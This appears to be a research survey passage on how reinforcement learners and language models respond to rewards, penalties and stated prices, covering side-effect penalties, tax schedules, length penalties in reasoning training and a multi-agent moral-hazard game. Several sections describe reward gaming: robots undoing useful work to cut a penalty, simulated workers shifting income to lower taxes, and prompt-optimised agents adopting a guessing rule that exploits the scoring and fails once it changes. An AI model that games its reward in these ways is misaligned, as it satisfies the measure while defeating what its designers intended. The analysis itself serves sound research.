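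Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, penalise actions whose outcomes differ from those a designer prefers. If *p* is the distribution of outcomes associated with an action and *q* the preferred distribution, the new reward is

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - k\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big) .$$

This KL divergence measures a departure from preferred *outcomes*, whereas KL-bounded choice charges for a departure from a default policy. The penalty isn't generally potential-based, so it can change the best behaviour. Wu and colleagues give a condition under which it doesn't. Suppose that every state has a single best action, that its value exceeds that of any alternative by at least Δ, and that the divergence never exceeds *C*. The same actions remain best if

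$$\frac{kC}{1-\gamma} < \Delta .$$

The penalty can lower any policy's total discounted reward by at most kC/(1 − γ). If this amount is smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best, the penalty can't change which action is best. If several actions tie for best, even a tiny penalty can decide between them, but the agent still loses no more than this amount of task reward.

In their worked example, one action earns 1 point but has a divergence of ln 4, and the other earns nothing and has no divergence. The switching point is *k* = 1/ln 4, or about 0.72. The condition gives the exact threshold in this one-step decision, but in longer tasks it can be too cautious to be useful. Wu and colleagues' main experiment used *k* = 0.01 and a divergence of up to about 6.9. With a discount of 0.99, the condition's left side would be 6.9, but the whole task gives at most 1 point, so the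 guarantee does not apply to that experiment.

The experiment used DoorKey, a task from the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds, in which an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The penalty rose with the agent's straight-line distance from the goal. After two million training steps, agents with the penalty succeeded 98% of the time and averaged 29 steps per episode, while agents without it succeeded 90.5% of the time and averaged 75 steps.

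An agent that fails without the penalty doesn't prefer to fail, since only reaching the goal earns a reward. The difference therefore comes from how well the agents learned to reach it. The difference is uncertain, because each average covers only three training runs and Wu and colleagues don't report the runs separately. A single slow run at 75.5% would produce the reported 90.5% average if the other two reached 98%.

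It is also unclear which part of the penalty helped, because the only control group had no penalty. The divergence is 2.76 even at the goal, so the agent lost at least 0.028 points per step wherever it was. This fixed penalty rewards finishing quickly, while the part that varies with distance indicates roughly where to go, which can mislead an agent whose key lies in the other direction. Wu and colleagues have designed a study with six groups, including a fixed penalty alone, a plain distance penalty, a potential-based bonus and their penalty without its fixed part, but the results are not yet available.

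### Payments from another learner

The incentives so far stayed fixed while the agent learned. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let agents learn what rewards to give one another. In their two-player Escape Room game, an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if the other agent pulls a lever and loses 1 point. Without a reward from the other agent, neither has a reason to pull the lever. A reward of just over 1 point should be enough to change that, and would leave the agent giving it with almost 9.

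Ordinary policy-gradient agents that could send payments of 1.1, 1.5 or 2 points only sometimes solved the game, and results varied widely across 20 runs. The difficulty is in training the sender, which loses the points at once, while the recipient changes its behaviour only after its weights have been updated, usually over several episodes. Standard training counts only rewards within an episode, so the sender gets little signal that sending the payment was worthwhile.

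Yang and colleagues solved this by having the payer calculate how its payments would change the recipient's next update. If η stands for the payer's payment rule, θ′ for the recipient's weights after the update and *J* for the payer's own return before the cost of the payments, the payer adjusts η in the direction

$$\nabla_\eta J = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'} J .$$

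The first factor measures how the payment changes the recipient, and the second measures how that change affects the payer. With this method, the agents' combined return came close to the maximum, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three. The method also made every agent act randomly at least a set share of the time, so that each recipient sometimes pulled the lever.

In a second game, one agent cleaned a river while the other collected apples and gave the cleaner rewards for cleaning. Late in training, the apple collector also started rewarding cleaning shots that missed. Yang and colleagues note that the recipient may change its behaviour after such mistaken rewards. The recipient would then be responding correctly to a reward given by mistake. Learned rewards can also favour the agent that gives them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better jointly if both cooperate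 but each gains by defecting, an agent using this method rewarded an ordinary learner for cooperating while defecting against it.

### Taxes and the timing of income

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) uses an income tax as the incentive. Simulated workers gather materials, trade them and build houses. A planner sets the tax rates for each of ten tax years, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The workers learn to maximise a utility that rises with after-tax income and falls with labour, while the planner learns to maximise social welfare.

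An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16% improvement in equality times productivity over the Saez formula, a standard method for calculating optimal taxes. The 2021 figures are just over 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. In a simple economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner found nearly the same taxes as the formula.

Both versions report that highly paid workers learned to alternate between years of high and low income. This is a best response to a tax whose rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20% on the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total, but one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 60. If the two rates are swapped, the steady worker pays 40 and the uneven one still pays 60. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues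 saw no such shifting under a version of the US federal tax, whose rates rise with income. If the alternation were random, it would have appeared under that tax too.

The workers also affected one another. When the planner raised the rate on high incomes, the most skilled worker bought fewer materials. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of less skilled workers, who earned too little to pay that rate. A model of each worker's response in isolation would not include this effect.

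Early in training, workers earn so little that labour costs and taxes can outweigh their income, and they may stop working before they learn to do it well. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues introduced labour costs gradually and added taxes later. They also exposed workers to many random tax rates, which the workers could observe, so that the network could respond to a new rate without further training.

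In the 2020 version's trial with human participants, a learned tax schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the welfare measure and on people responding only in the ways that were simulated. Workers in the simulation can't hide income, for example. *LLM Economist* (2025) later replaced the trained workers with prompted language models, for which a tax is a stated incentive.

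### Side-effect penalties and offsetting

A designer can't list every object that a robot should leave alone, so some researchers penalise any difference between the actual world and a baseline, such as the world as it would have been without the robot. Some baselines can give the robot a reason to undo its own useful work.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt that would otherwise carry it over the edge, and the run then lasts another 20 steps. The designer subtracts 1 point for each step on which the vase's condition differs from what it would have been if the robot had done nothing from the start. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would soon have broken, so keeping it safe loses the robot nearly 20 points. The robot therefore scores highest by lifting the vase off, collecting its 10 points and putting the vase back on the belt.

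Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) discuss this problem, known as offsetting, in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. Their penalty measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach various states, compared with a baseline. Using the starting state as the baseline would remove the robot's reason to break the vase, since the vase was intact at the start. But it would also penalize the robot for changes that people make. Eating a meal can't be undone, for example, so the robot would have a reason to take a meal away from someone about to eat it.

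The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step. If the robot loses 1 point each time it changes what will happen to the vase, lifting the vase off earns 10 − 1 = 9 points. Putting it back would be another change and would lower the total to 8, so the robot leaves the vase where it is safe.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) use the same comparison in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

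$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big| ,$$

where *Q_i* is the value for auxiliary goal *i* and ∅ means doing nothing. The absolute value means that the agent pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them.

The stepwise baseline also has a drawback. If the robot opens a window to do its job and rain is about to come in, closing the window counts as a change compared with leaving it open. The robot would lose points for opening the window and again for closing it, so the penalty discourages offsetting in a case where it would be useful. If the penalty were more than 10 points per change, the robot would let the vase fall.

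In all these cases the robot behaves as a best responder. Training it for longer would make the unwanted behaviour more reliable.

### Reward formulas for shorter reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that reason at length in writing before they answer. Because every token adds expense and delay, developers often add a length penalty in training. Three designs from 2025 use different formulas for this penalty.

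The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compares several answers to the same problem. An answer of length ℓ gets a length score of

$$0.5 - \frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}} ,$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lengths of the shortest and longest answers in the group. The trainer multiplies this score by a weight and adds it to the reward. Wrong answers receive the score only when it is negative, so a wrong answer gains nothing by being short. The difference between the shortest and longest correct answers is 1 point before weighting, whether they are 50 or 5,000 tokens apart. The team found that the penalty could slow learning early on, so it trained without the penalty first.

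Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give wrong answers 0 and correct answers

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right) ,$$

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The mean and standard deviation are those of correct answers to the same problem. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.9, and no correct answer earns less than 0.8. An answer that is right 90% of the time therefore earns at least 0.72 on average, however long it is. One that is right 70% of the time earns at most 0.70, however short it is. The longer answer always pays in this case, but with α = 0.4 it might not.

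In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) train a model to meet a target length stated in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, minus 0.0003 for every token above or below the target, so one that overshoots by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. A correct answer still scores higher than a wrong answer of the right length unless it misses the target by more than about 3,300 tokens.

### When a longer answer still pays

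The simplest formula gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts λ points for every token, whether the answer is right or wrong. Writing *n* more tokens therefore increases the expected score only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than λ*n*. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment with this formula on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, at λ = 0.005. After 50 training steps, the model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

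The average reward in the table is accuracy minus 0.005 times length in tokens, leaving out a small KL penalty. The model's reward rose even though its accuracy fell. Using 49 fewer tokens added 0.245 points, while the drop in accuracy subtracted only 0.183.

| Test set | Tokens, start → step 50 | Accuracy, start → step 50 | Average reward at start | At step 30 | At step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
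| GSM8K | 78.4 → 29.4 | 53.9% → 35.6% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 97.3 → 39.5 | 15.3% → 8.1% | −0.33 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| SVAMP | 40.1 → 16.6 | 64.3% → 54.3% | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| MultiArith | 41.3 → 17.7 | 97.8% → 83.9% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On GSM8K and the harder GSM-Hard, the reward rose throughout training. A developer who dislikes the shorter answers there should lower the length penalty, since more training would probably shorten them further. On the two easier sets, the reward rose at first and then fell. By step 50, the model's answers on those sets were too short to maximize the reward, even with the length penalty. A model that maximized its reward would shorten its answers by different amounts for different problems, but this one shortened them by 57% to 63% on all four sets. It seems to have learned to write shorter answers in general.

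On GSM-Hard, the average reward is negative even at step 50, so a model that wrote nothing would do better. A per-step penalty creates the same incentive to quit. Many developers avoid it by applying the penalty only to correct answers. In the version described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 − γℓ and a wrong one earns 0, where γ is now the penalty per token and ℓ is the length in tokens.

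Suppose a model uses 3,000 tokens on a problem and then gets it right 10% of the time. If the penalty applies to every answer, trying earns more on average than giving up only when the penalty is below 0.1/3,000, or about 0.00003 per token. If it applies only to correct answers, trying earns more at any penalty below 1/3,000 per token, a limit ten times higher.

### Over-shortening that lowers the model's own reward

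Penalizing length only in correct answers does not always stop a model from shortening its answers too much. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, another small model, for 1,200 steps on maths problems. Apart from a point for correct formatting, a correct answer earned 1 + 0.3(1 − ℓ/*L*), where ℓ is the answer's length and *L* is the maximum length. A wrong answer earned −*b*(1 − ℓ/*L*), and the researchers varied *b*. The table shows the results on MATH-500, a standard set of harder maths problems.

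| Run | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| *b* = 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| *b* = 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| *b* = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| *b* = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| *b* = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

In this case, training moved the model from a better policy to a worse one, as measured by its own reward. A correct answer earns at most 1.3, so the second run averaged at most 0.596 × 1.3, or about 0.77. The untrained model averaged at least 0.888, since each of its correct answers earned at least 1. The same calculation applies to the three runs with *b* above zero. No sensitivity, habit or taste for brevity is needed to explain these results.

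Lee and colleagues blame the training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Like REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, it compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers, but it then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are correct, only their lengths differ, and each answer's adjusted reward is

$$\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{sd}(r)} = -\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell)} .$$

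The 0.3 cancels out, so a brevity bonus of 0.001 would have just as strong an effect in such a group, because there is nothing else to learn from. These groups are common for a capable model. If it solved every problem 89% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 would be entirely correct, and the share is higher when some problems are easier than others. At the KL-bounded optimum, by contrast, the effect of a penalty depends on its size.

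Lee and colleagues attribute the collapses mainly to the penalty for wrong answers, but their evidence for this is weaker. All three runs with the penalty collapsed, but so did one of the two without it. If the penalty made no difference, the one surviving run would still be one of those two 40% of the time. They report a similar pattern across 11 reward designs, but their explanation assumes that longer wrong answers lose more, while under the formula above, *shorter* ones do. They also argue that the adjusted reward grows without limit as lengths converge, but dividing by the standard deviation keeps it below 4 in a group of 16.

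Their remedy lowers the brevity bonus when accuracy drops and adjusts the length budget as answers get shorter. With it, the model used 62% fewer tokens on MATH-500 at about the original accuracy. So a policy that gave much shorter answers with nearly the same accuracy was possible, but the collapsed runs had not reached it.

*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) finds a milder version of the same problem. It compares length penalties with weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. The stronger penalties shortened answers faster, but they also reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length. If each model had found its best response, a stronger penalty would have led to shorter answers, but each model would have been as accurate as possible for its length. The extra loss of accuracy therefore came from how the models learned. Early in training, shorter answers were more often correct, so cutting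 length seemed harmless. This link weakened as training went on, but the penalty continued to favor shorter answers.

A length penalty on the whole answer also discourages its useful steps. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), such a penalty cut length by more than 56% on average but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9%. Spreading the penalty evenly over the steps averaged 53.4% accuracy across the tests, with 4,676 tokens per answer. The paper's method, which spreads the penalty unevenly, reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens.

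### Whether thrift carries over to other tasks

GSM-Hard differs from the problems the small Llama model trained on, so results there give some evidence on whether a length penalty affects untrained tasks. The model's answers became 59% shorter, almost as large a cut as on GSM8K, but its accuracy fell by nearly half, compared with about a third on GSM8K.

GSM-Hard is still school maths, but Aggarwal and Welleck tested L1 on other subjects and found that a model trained on maths also followed length targets on logic and general-knowledge questions. This differs from the transfer to GSM-Hard because the prompt told the model how long each answer should be. The result shows that the model had learned to follow a stated target in new settings, but not that it could judge when a longer answer was worth the extra tokens. The penalties in both experiments depended only on the length of the text,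 so a model that has learned to write less may still be wasteful with paid searches or other tools.

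## Prompt experiments on choices with stated costs

An operator may be able to get a model to use fewer paid searches by stating a price in the prompt, without retraining the model. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a game to test how models respond to stated prices. In the game, one agent pays for information that protects another.

### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

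In the two-agent version, each agent has a case with four options of known value. One option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. In Malenfant's worked example, the first agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the one worth 13 is unsafe. The agent should choose the option worth 8, but it can't know that without a warning.

Before the final choices, each agent either works for itself or makes a query. An agent that works for itself answers an easy question about its own case, such as which option has the lowest value, and earns a local reward of 0.35. An agent that makes a query incurs a query cost, *k*, learns which of the other agent's options is unsafe, and can post a warning on a public board. Each agent then earns 0.15 for choosing its own best safe option. If both choose correctly, they also share a team reward of 1 point.

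An agent that pays therefore loses *k* and the local reward. Its warning directly helps only its partner, so the payer benefits only through its share of the team reward. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982 as moral hazard in teams.

### The predicted switching point

In the full game, whether paying is worthwhile depends on what the partner does. Malenfant removed that uncertainty in a second experiment by scripting the partner's behaviour. The tested agent then always makes the right final choice, and the team succeeds exactly when the tested agent pays. If α is its share of the team reward, its payoffs are

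$$U_{\text{pay}} = 0.15 + \alpha - k, \qquad U_{\text{local}} = 0.15 + 0.35 .$$

The two are equal when

$$\alpha^* = 0.35 + k .$$

At a query cost of 0.10, a best responder pays only if it gets more than 45% of the team reward. With a smaller share, paying loses the agent points but still raises the pair's combined payoff, because it adds a team reward of 1 point and takes away at most 0.75 points, even at the experiment's highest query cost of 0.40.

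Malenfant tested five models on 67 combinations of cost and share, using nine costs and shares between 0 and 1, and collected 45 decisions from each model per combination. The prompt listed the payoff of each action and set the agent's private payoff as the objective. When asked separately which action had the higher payoff, four models were always right, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra was right 99.7% of the time. The table shows how often each model paid for the query.

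| Effect of paying on the agent's payoff | GPT-5.6 Sol | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Opus 4.8 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0.10 to 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 59% | 72% | 97% |
| Loss of 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 15% | 67% | 99.8% |
| No effect | 69% | 3% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gain of 0.05 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Nemotron and OpenAI's Sol behaved almost exactly like best responders. Malenfant also estimated the share of the team reward at which each model pays half the time. Across the nine costs, this threshold differed from the predicted boundary by an average of 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Anthropic's Opus. Meta's Muse and Anthropic's Fable paid more than half the time at every combination, so they have no threshold to estimate.

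The differences between these errors mean little. The shares in the experiment were 0.05 apart near the boundary, and Malenfant found the halfway point by drawing a straight line between neighbouring rates. A perfect best responder would therefore seem to switch 0.025 too early if it always paid when indifferent, and 0.025 too late if it never did. This accounts for almost all of Nemotron's error. Sol's error is smaller because Sol paid in about two thirds of ties, not because it weighed the costs more precisely.

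### How Opus can track the boundary and still pay at a loss

Opus paid in 46.3% of all the decisions where paying lowered its payoff, even though its average boundary error was only 0.030. Both can be true because the threshold depends only on decisions close to the boundary, where Opus's rate of paying jumps from 15% to 100%. Farther below the boundary, the rate is high again. Opus paid in 15% of decisions (60 of 405) when paying would lose it 0.05, but in 59% (586 of 990) when it would lose more. When its share of the team reward was zero, so that paying lost it at least 0.35 and gained it nothing, it paid about 67% of the time. As the share rises, Opus's rate of paying first falls below 50% and then rises back above it, and the threshold reflects only the rise.

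Opus paid much less often when its share rose from zero to just below the boundary, even though the higher share made paying less of a sacrifice. If only the agent's own payoff counts, this result conflicts with every response model in which an action becomes more likely as its payoff rises. Best response, logit response and KL-bounded choice all rule it out, whatever the sensitivity or default.

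Malenfant asked the models for a one-line reason with each decision. Near the boundary, Opus compares the two payoffs and picks the larger in most of its reasons. When it paid at a loss, it usually made the same comparison correctly but rejected the larger payoff because taking it would lead the other agent to an unsafe choice. Malenfant calls this a safety override that becomes common when the conflict is larger, but that doesn't explain why a bigger loss to the agent should make the override more likely. Perhaps Opus treats a share of zero as an ethical test and a near-tie as arithmetic. An experimenter could check this by comparing Opus's choices at a share of 0 with no query cost and at a share of 0.40 with a query cost of 0.40. Paying loses the agent 0.35 in both cases, so the size of the loss couldn't explain any difference in behaviour.

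Fable gave up the local reward in 97.9% of the losing decisions and did not distinguish between small and large losses. One reason it gave was "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". But it also gave up the reward about 95% of the time when its share was zero, where keeping the reward would have gained it 0.35 or more.

### The same models in the full game

In the full game, the partner is another copy of the same model, and it may fail to pay or ignore a warning. With equal shares, each agent gets 0.65 − *k* if both pay and the warnings work, and 0.35 if both work for themselves. Both therefore do better by paying as long as *k* is below 0.30. But an agent whose partner pays can keep its local reward and get 0.50, so paying is a best response only up to a cost of 0.15. Even then, the partner has to be likely enough to pay. The minimum probability is

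$$\frac{0.35 + k}{0.50} ,$$

which is 70% at no cost, 90% at a cost of 0.10 and 100% at 0.15.

The table shows how often each model paid, based on 45 games at each cost.

| Query cost | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Muse Spark 1.1 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 49% | 77% | 56% |
| 0.10 | 99% | 90% | 39% | 48% | 27% |
| 0.15 | 99% | 87% | 36% | 52% | 6% |
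| 0.20 | 78% | 53% | 31% | 53% | 1% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 46% | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 4% | 13% | 24% | 3% | 0% |

Fable reacted much more strongly to cost here than in the scripted game. It chose the query 55.6% of the time when it was free and 5.6% of the time when it cost 0.15. In the scripted game, raising the cost from 0 to 0.40 reduced how often Fable paid by only 1.8 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero.

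Sol changed in the opposite direction. It never paid at a loss in the scripted game, but in the full game it paid 70% to 80% of the time at costs between 0.20 and 0.30, where paying is never a best response, whatever the partner does. Sol therefore looks more selfish than Fable in the scripted game but more generous in the full game at those costs.

Uncertainty about the partner may explain Fable's change. In the scripted game, paying was certain to prevent an unsafe choice. In the full game, it rarely helped. When the query was free, Fable paid 56% of the time, but only about 6% of its agents received a correct warning and then made the right choice. Fable's teams never succeeded at any cost level. An agent that cared about its partner but doubted that the warning would help could pay in the scripted game and not in the full one.

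Sol's choices need a different explanation, possibly that it expects an identical partner to choose as it does. Such an agent would compare both paying with neither paying, and would stop paying at a cost of 0.30 instead of 0.15. Sol's rate does drop steeply after 0.30, though it also drops somewhat after 0.15. Its behaviour in larger groups also fits this explanation. With ten agents and a cost of 0.10, the team reward depends on all ten, and Sol's agents each paid 96% of the time. If they acted independently, the chance that the other nine all paid was about 69%, so paying raised an agent's expected team reward by about 0.35 but lost the agent 0.45. Opus paid 90% of the time with one partner but only 15% of the time in a group of ten, which is closer to what a best responder would do.

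Muse's results in the full game are harder to interpret because most of its answers at high costs were malformed, and the scoring program replaces a missing or malformed first action with working for oneself. As the cost rose, Muse's rate of paying fell from 77% to 3%, and the share of its answers in the required format fell from 72% to 3%. It never earned the local reward at any cost level. Higher costs clearly changed what Muse wrote, but these results don't show that it chose not to pay. One possible cause of the malformed answers is the limit of 4,098 tokens per answer, which a model that deliberates for longer might exceed. Malenfant found that a much higher limit greatly improved the format of two other models' answers, though their teams still never succeeded.

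### One sensitivity per model

The two versions of Malenfant's game give little support for the idea that each model has a single sensitivity, which an operator could measure in one task and use to set prices in another. In the full game, Fable's log-odds of paying fell by about 3 as the cost rose by 0.15, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 20 if the model counts reward at face value. In the scripted game, Fable paid almost every time at a cost of 0.40, whereas an agent with that sensitivity that paid 99.9% of the time at no cost would have paid only about 25% of the time.

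Sol's sensitivity also differs between the two versions. In the scripted game, Sol went from never paying to always paying when its payoff from doing so changed by 0.10, which implies a sensitivity of at least about 100. In the full game, the fall in how often it paid between costs of 0.15 and 0.40 implies about 30. Even this may be too high, because a model may expect less of its partner when the cost rises, which would explain part of the fall.

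Pechon-Elkins and Chun had a similar difficulty when they fitted logit sensitivities to seven models over 1,855 games. They released the work in March 2026 as a measure of strategic sophistication, then withdrew much of it after checking the raw transcripts. In their bluffing game, an agent draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one, and the opponent can challenge the claim. The corrected sensitivities for this game are 1.11 for GPT-4o mini, 0.85 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.62 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

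In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the sensitivity estimates for the same five models were all zero, with upper limits below 0.002. Zero sensitivity would mean random choice, but the models cooperated about 90% of the time, so they were responding to something the payoff formula left out. The estimates were zero because the formula mostly rated defecting higher, and no positive sensitivity can make an agent prefer the lower-rated action.

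The estimates from the bluffing game have a different weakness. They measure sensitivity to payoffs that the models never faced, because the formula that Pechon-Elkins and Chun used credits a successful bluff with the number claimed plus 2 points, and the game as played awarded neither. A much simpler rule, that each model bluffs at its own fixed rate, predicted held-out choices at least as well as the logit models did. GPT-4o mini had the highest sensitivity but bluffed least often, so a high value does not indicate a bold or skilful player.

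Some of the original estimates mostly reflected default moves rather than the models' choices. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and models that reasoned at length often used them all before giving an answer. The program then filled in a default move. These defaults made up 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's in the bluffing game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the default was to defect, so Kimi K2 appeared to shrewdly exploit its cooperative opponents. Its first published sensitivity in that game, 1.10, came mostly from the default.

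These results support their warning against treating a fitted sensitivity as a measure of rationality. Even if an observer knew how much weight an agent gives to points, a single sensitivity would have to fit both Fable's indifference to cost in the scripted game and its strong reaction to cost in the full game.

### Paying for information that may not help

A query in Malenfant's game resembles a paid tool call, such as a web search. A tool is worth its price only if it improves the result enough. If a search raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 80%, and a right answer is worth 50 points, the search is worth up to 10 points. An agent that responds well to a price should therefore pay for some searches and skip others.

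Malenfant's experiments with optimised prompts show how the price can lead an agent to look for a free substitute. Each model used a method called GEPA to review its own scores and rewrite its instructions, with its weights unchanged. In the standard game, the option with the highest value is always the unsafe one. The agents aren't told this, but a model that sees the scores from many games can work it out. All three of Muse's optimised prompts included a rule to treat the highest-valued option as unsafe and choose the next one. Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its rate of paying fell from 51% to 0.3%.

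This was a good response to the scoring, because two agents that query and succeed average 0.55 points at a query cost of 0.10, while two that answer their local questions and guess correctly average 1 point. But the rule works only while the highest-valued option is the unsafe one. When Malenfant made the unsafe option independent of value, the teams' success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. In that last version, the guess never led to an unsafe choice, but it was always wrong because the agents passed over the highest-valued option, which was now safe.

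Malenfant designed another method, CREDIT, to keep agents paying for real information. It trains the instructions on sets of cases that look identical but differ in which options are unsafe, so no guessing rule can succeed on all of them. A query earns credit only if the result is better than it would have been without the query. With these instructions, Muse and Opus paid every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game.

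The instructions also made Opus pay for information that was worthless. When the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one, the highest-valued option was already the right choice, so a warning changed nothing. Opus still paid in every such case, and paying never improved the score. It could not have told from a single case that the information was useless, but its instructions had given it a fixed habit of paying, much as a length penalty can give a model a general habit of brevity.

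All these costs are in points, and a cost in tokens works differently. A model that tries to save points can reason about whether a query is worth it at any length up to the limit on its answer, but one that tries to save tokens uses some of them on that reasoning. A model might therefore respond precisely to the cost of a query in points and still waste tokens.

### Points against stipulated pain and pleasure

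An earlier experiment used costs with no fixed value in points. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told nine models to maximise their points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number earning that many points. In one version, they told the models that choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", and in another that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They varied the intensity on a numerical scale from 1 to 10 and on a verbal scale from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for pleasure. They ran each prompt 50 times. Without pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 every time.

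On the numerical pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was low and mostly avoided 3 once the pain passed a threshold. Each extra level of pain multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by 0.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.20 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Command R+. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every level. They almost always chose points over pleasure, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

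The verbal scale produced some odd results. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three quarters of trials when the pain was "extremely intense" but in at most 8% when it was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues suggest that these models did not rank the words as intended. If so, the models responded to a different penalty from the one the experimenters meant to impose.

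A switching point in this experiment is weak evidence that a model weighs pain against points. The point values never changed, so avoiding pain always meant giving up exactly 1 point. A model that followed a rule such as "avoid any pain above level 5" would switch in the same way, even if it had to give up 1,000 points. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to vary the points as well and check whether the switching point moves. Malenfant varied both sides of the trade-off. As the query cost rose from 0 to 0.40, Sol's threshold rose from 0.33 to 0.74, almost exactly the predicted amount.

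Keeling and colleagues do not treat their results as a test of whether models can feel anything. They think safety training explains why some models avoided pain at any intensity, and helpfulness training explains why some pursued points at any level of pleasure, since points were the user's stated goal. They also consider the possibility that a model imitates human choices by representing how pain and pleasure motivate people, without being motivated by either itself. The models they tested are several generations old, so the models' switching points are mainly of historical interest, but the competing explanations also apply to newer models.

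### What the choices reveal about motives

Sol's choices in the scripted game could equally reflect payoff maximisation or instruction-following, because the prompt displayed both payoffs and instructed the model to pursue its own. Either would lead it to choose the larger number. Removing the stated objective, or asking for the smaller payoff, would distinguish between these explanations. Keeling and colleagues' prompt has the same ambiguity, because it makes maximising points the goal.

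Fable understood the objective and paid anyway, so obedience doesn't explain its choices. Concern for the other agent is a natural explanation and fits Fable's stated reasons, but the scripted game doesn't rule out others. Paying always prevented an unsafe choice and raised the pair's combined payoff, so a model that maximised the combined payoff would have paid every time, and so would one that avoided anything labelled "unsafe". Malenfant also asked the models to include a check on either safety or format in each reason, which may have encouraged them to think about safety.

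The full game shows that any concern Fable has for its partner's safety is conditional. When Malenfant set the team reward to zero and the query cost to 0.10, Fable never paid, although the partner still faced the hidden hazard. Fable's agents made the unsafe choice two thirds of the time. A model that maximised the combined payoff would also have declined to pay, because the payer would lose 0.45 and the partner could gain only 0.15. But with the usual team reward and a cost of 0.20, such a model would have paid if it trusted its partner to do the same, and Fable almost never paid.

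To separate concern for others from a reaction to the word "unsafe", an experimenter could keep all the payoffs but describe the hidden option as disappointing instead of unsafe. A model that cared about its partner's payoff would pay as often as before. Another test could keep the word "unsafe" and vary how much the partner stands to lose. If payments rose with the partner's loss, the model would be responding to more than the label.

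A model may also recognise the kind of problem it faces and give the standard answer. Malenfant's scripted game reduces to a textbook comparison of costs and benefits that is displayed to the model, which may be why Sol and Nemotron solved it so exactly. Nemotron's near-perfect performance did not carry over to the full game, where it had to work out the comparison itself. It made the query only 49% of the time when doing so was free and 24% of the time at a cost of 0.40, and only about half its answers at the higher costs were in the required format.

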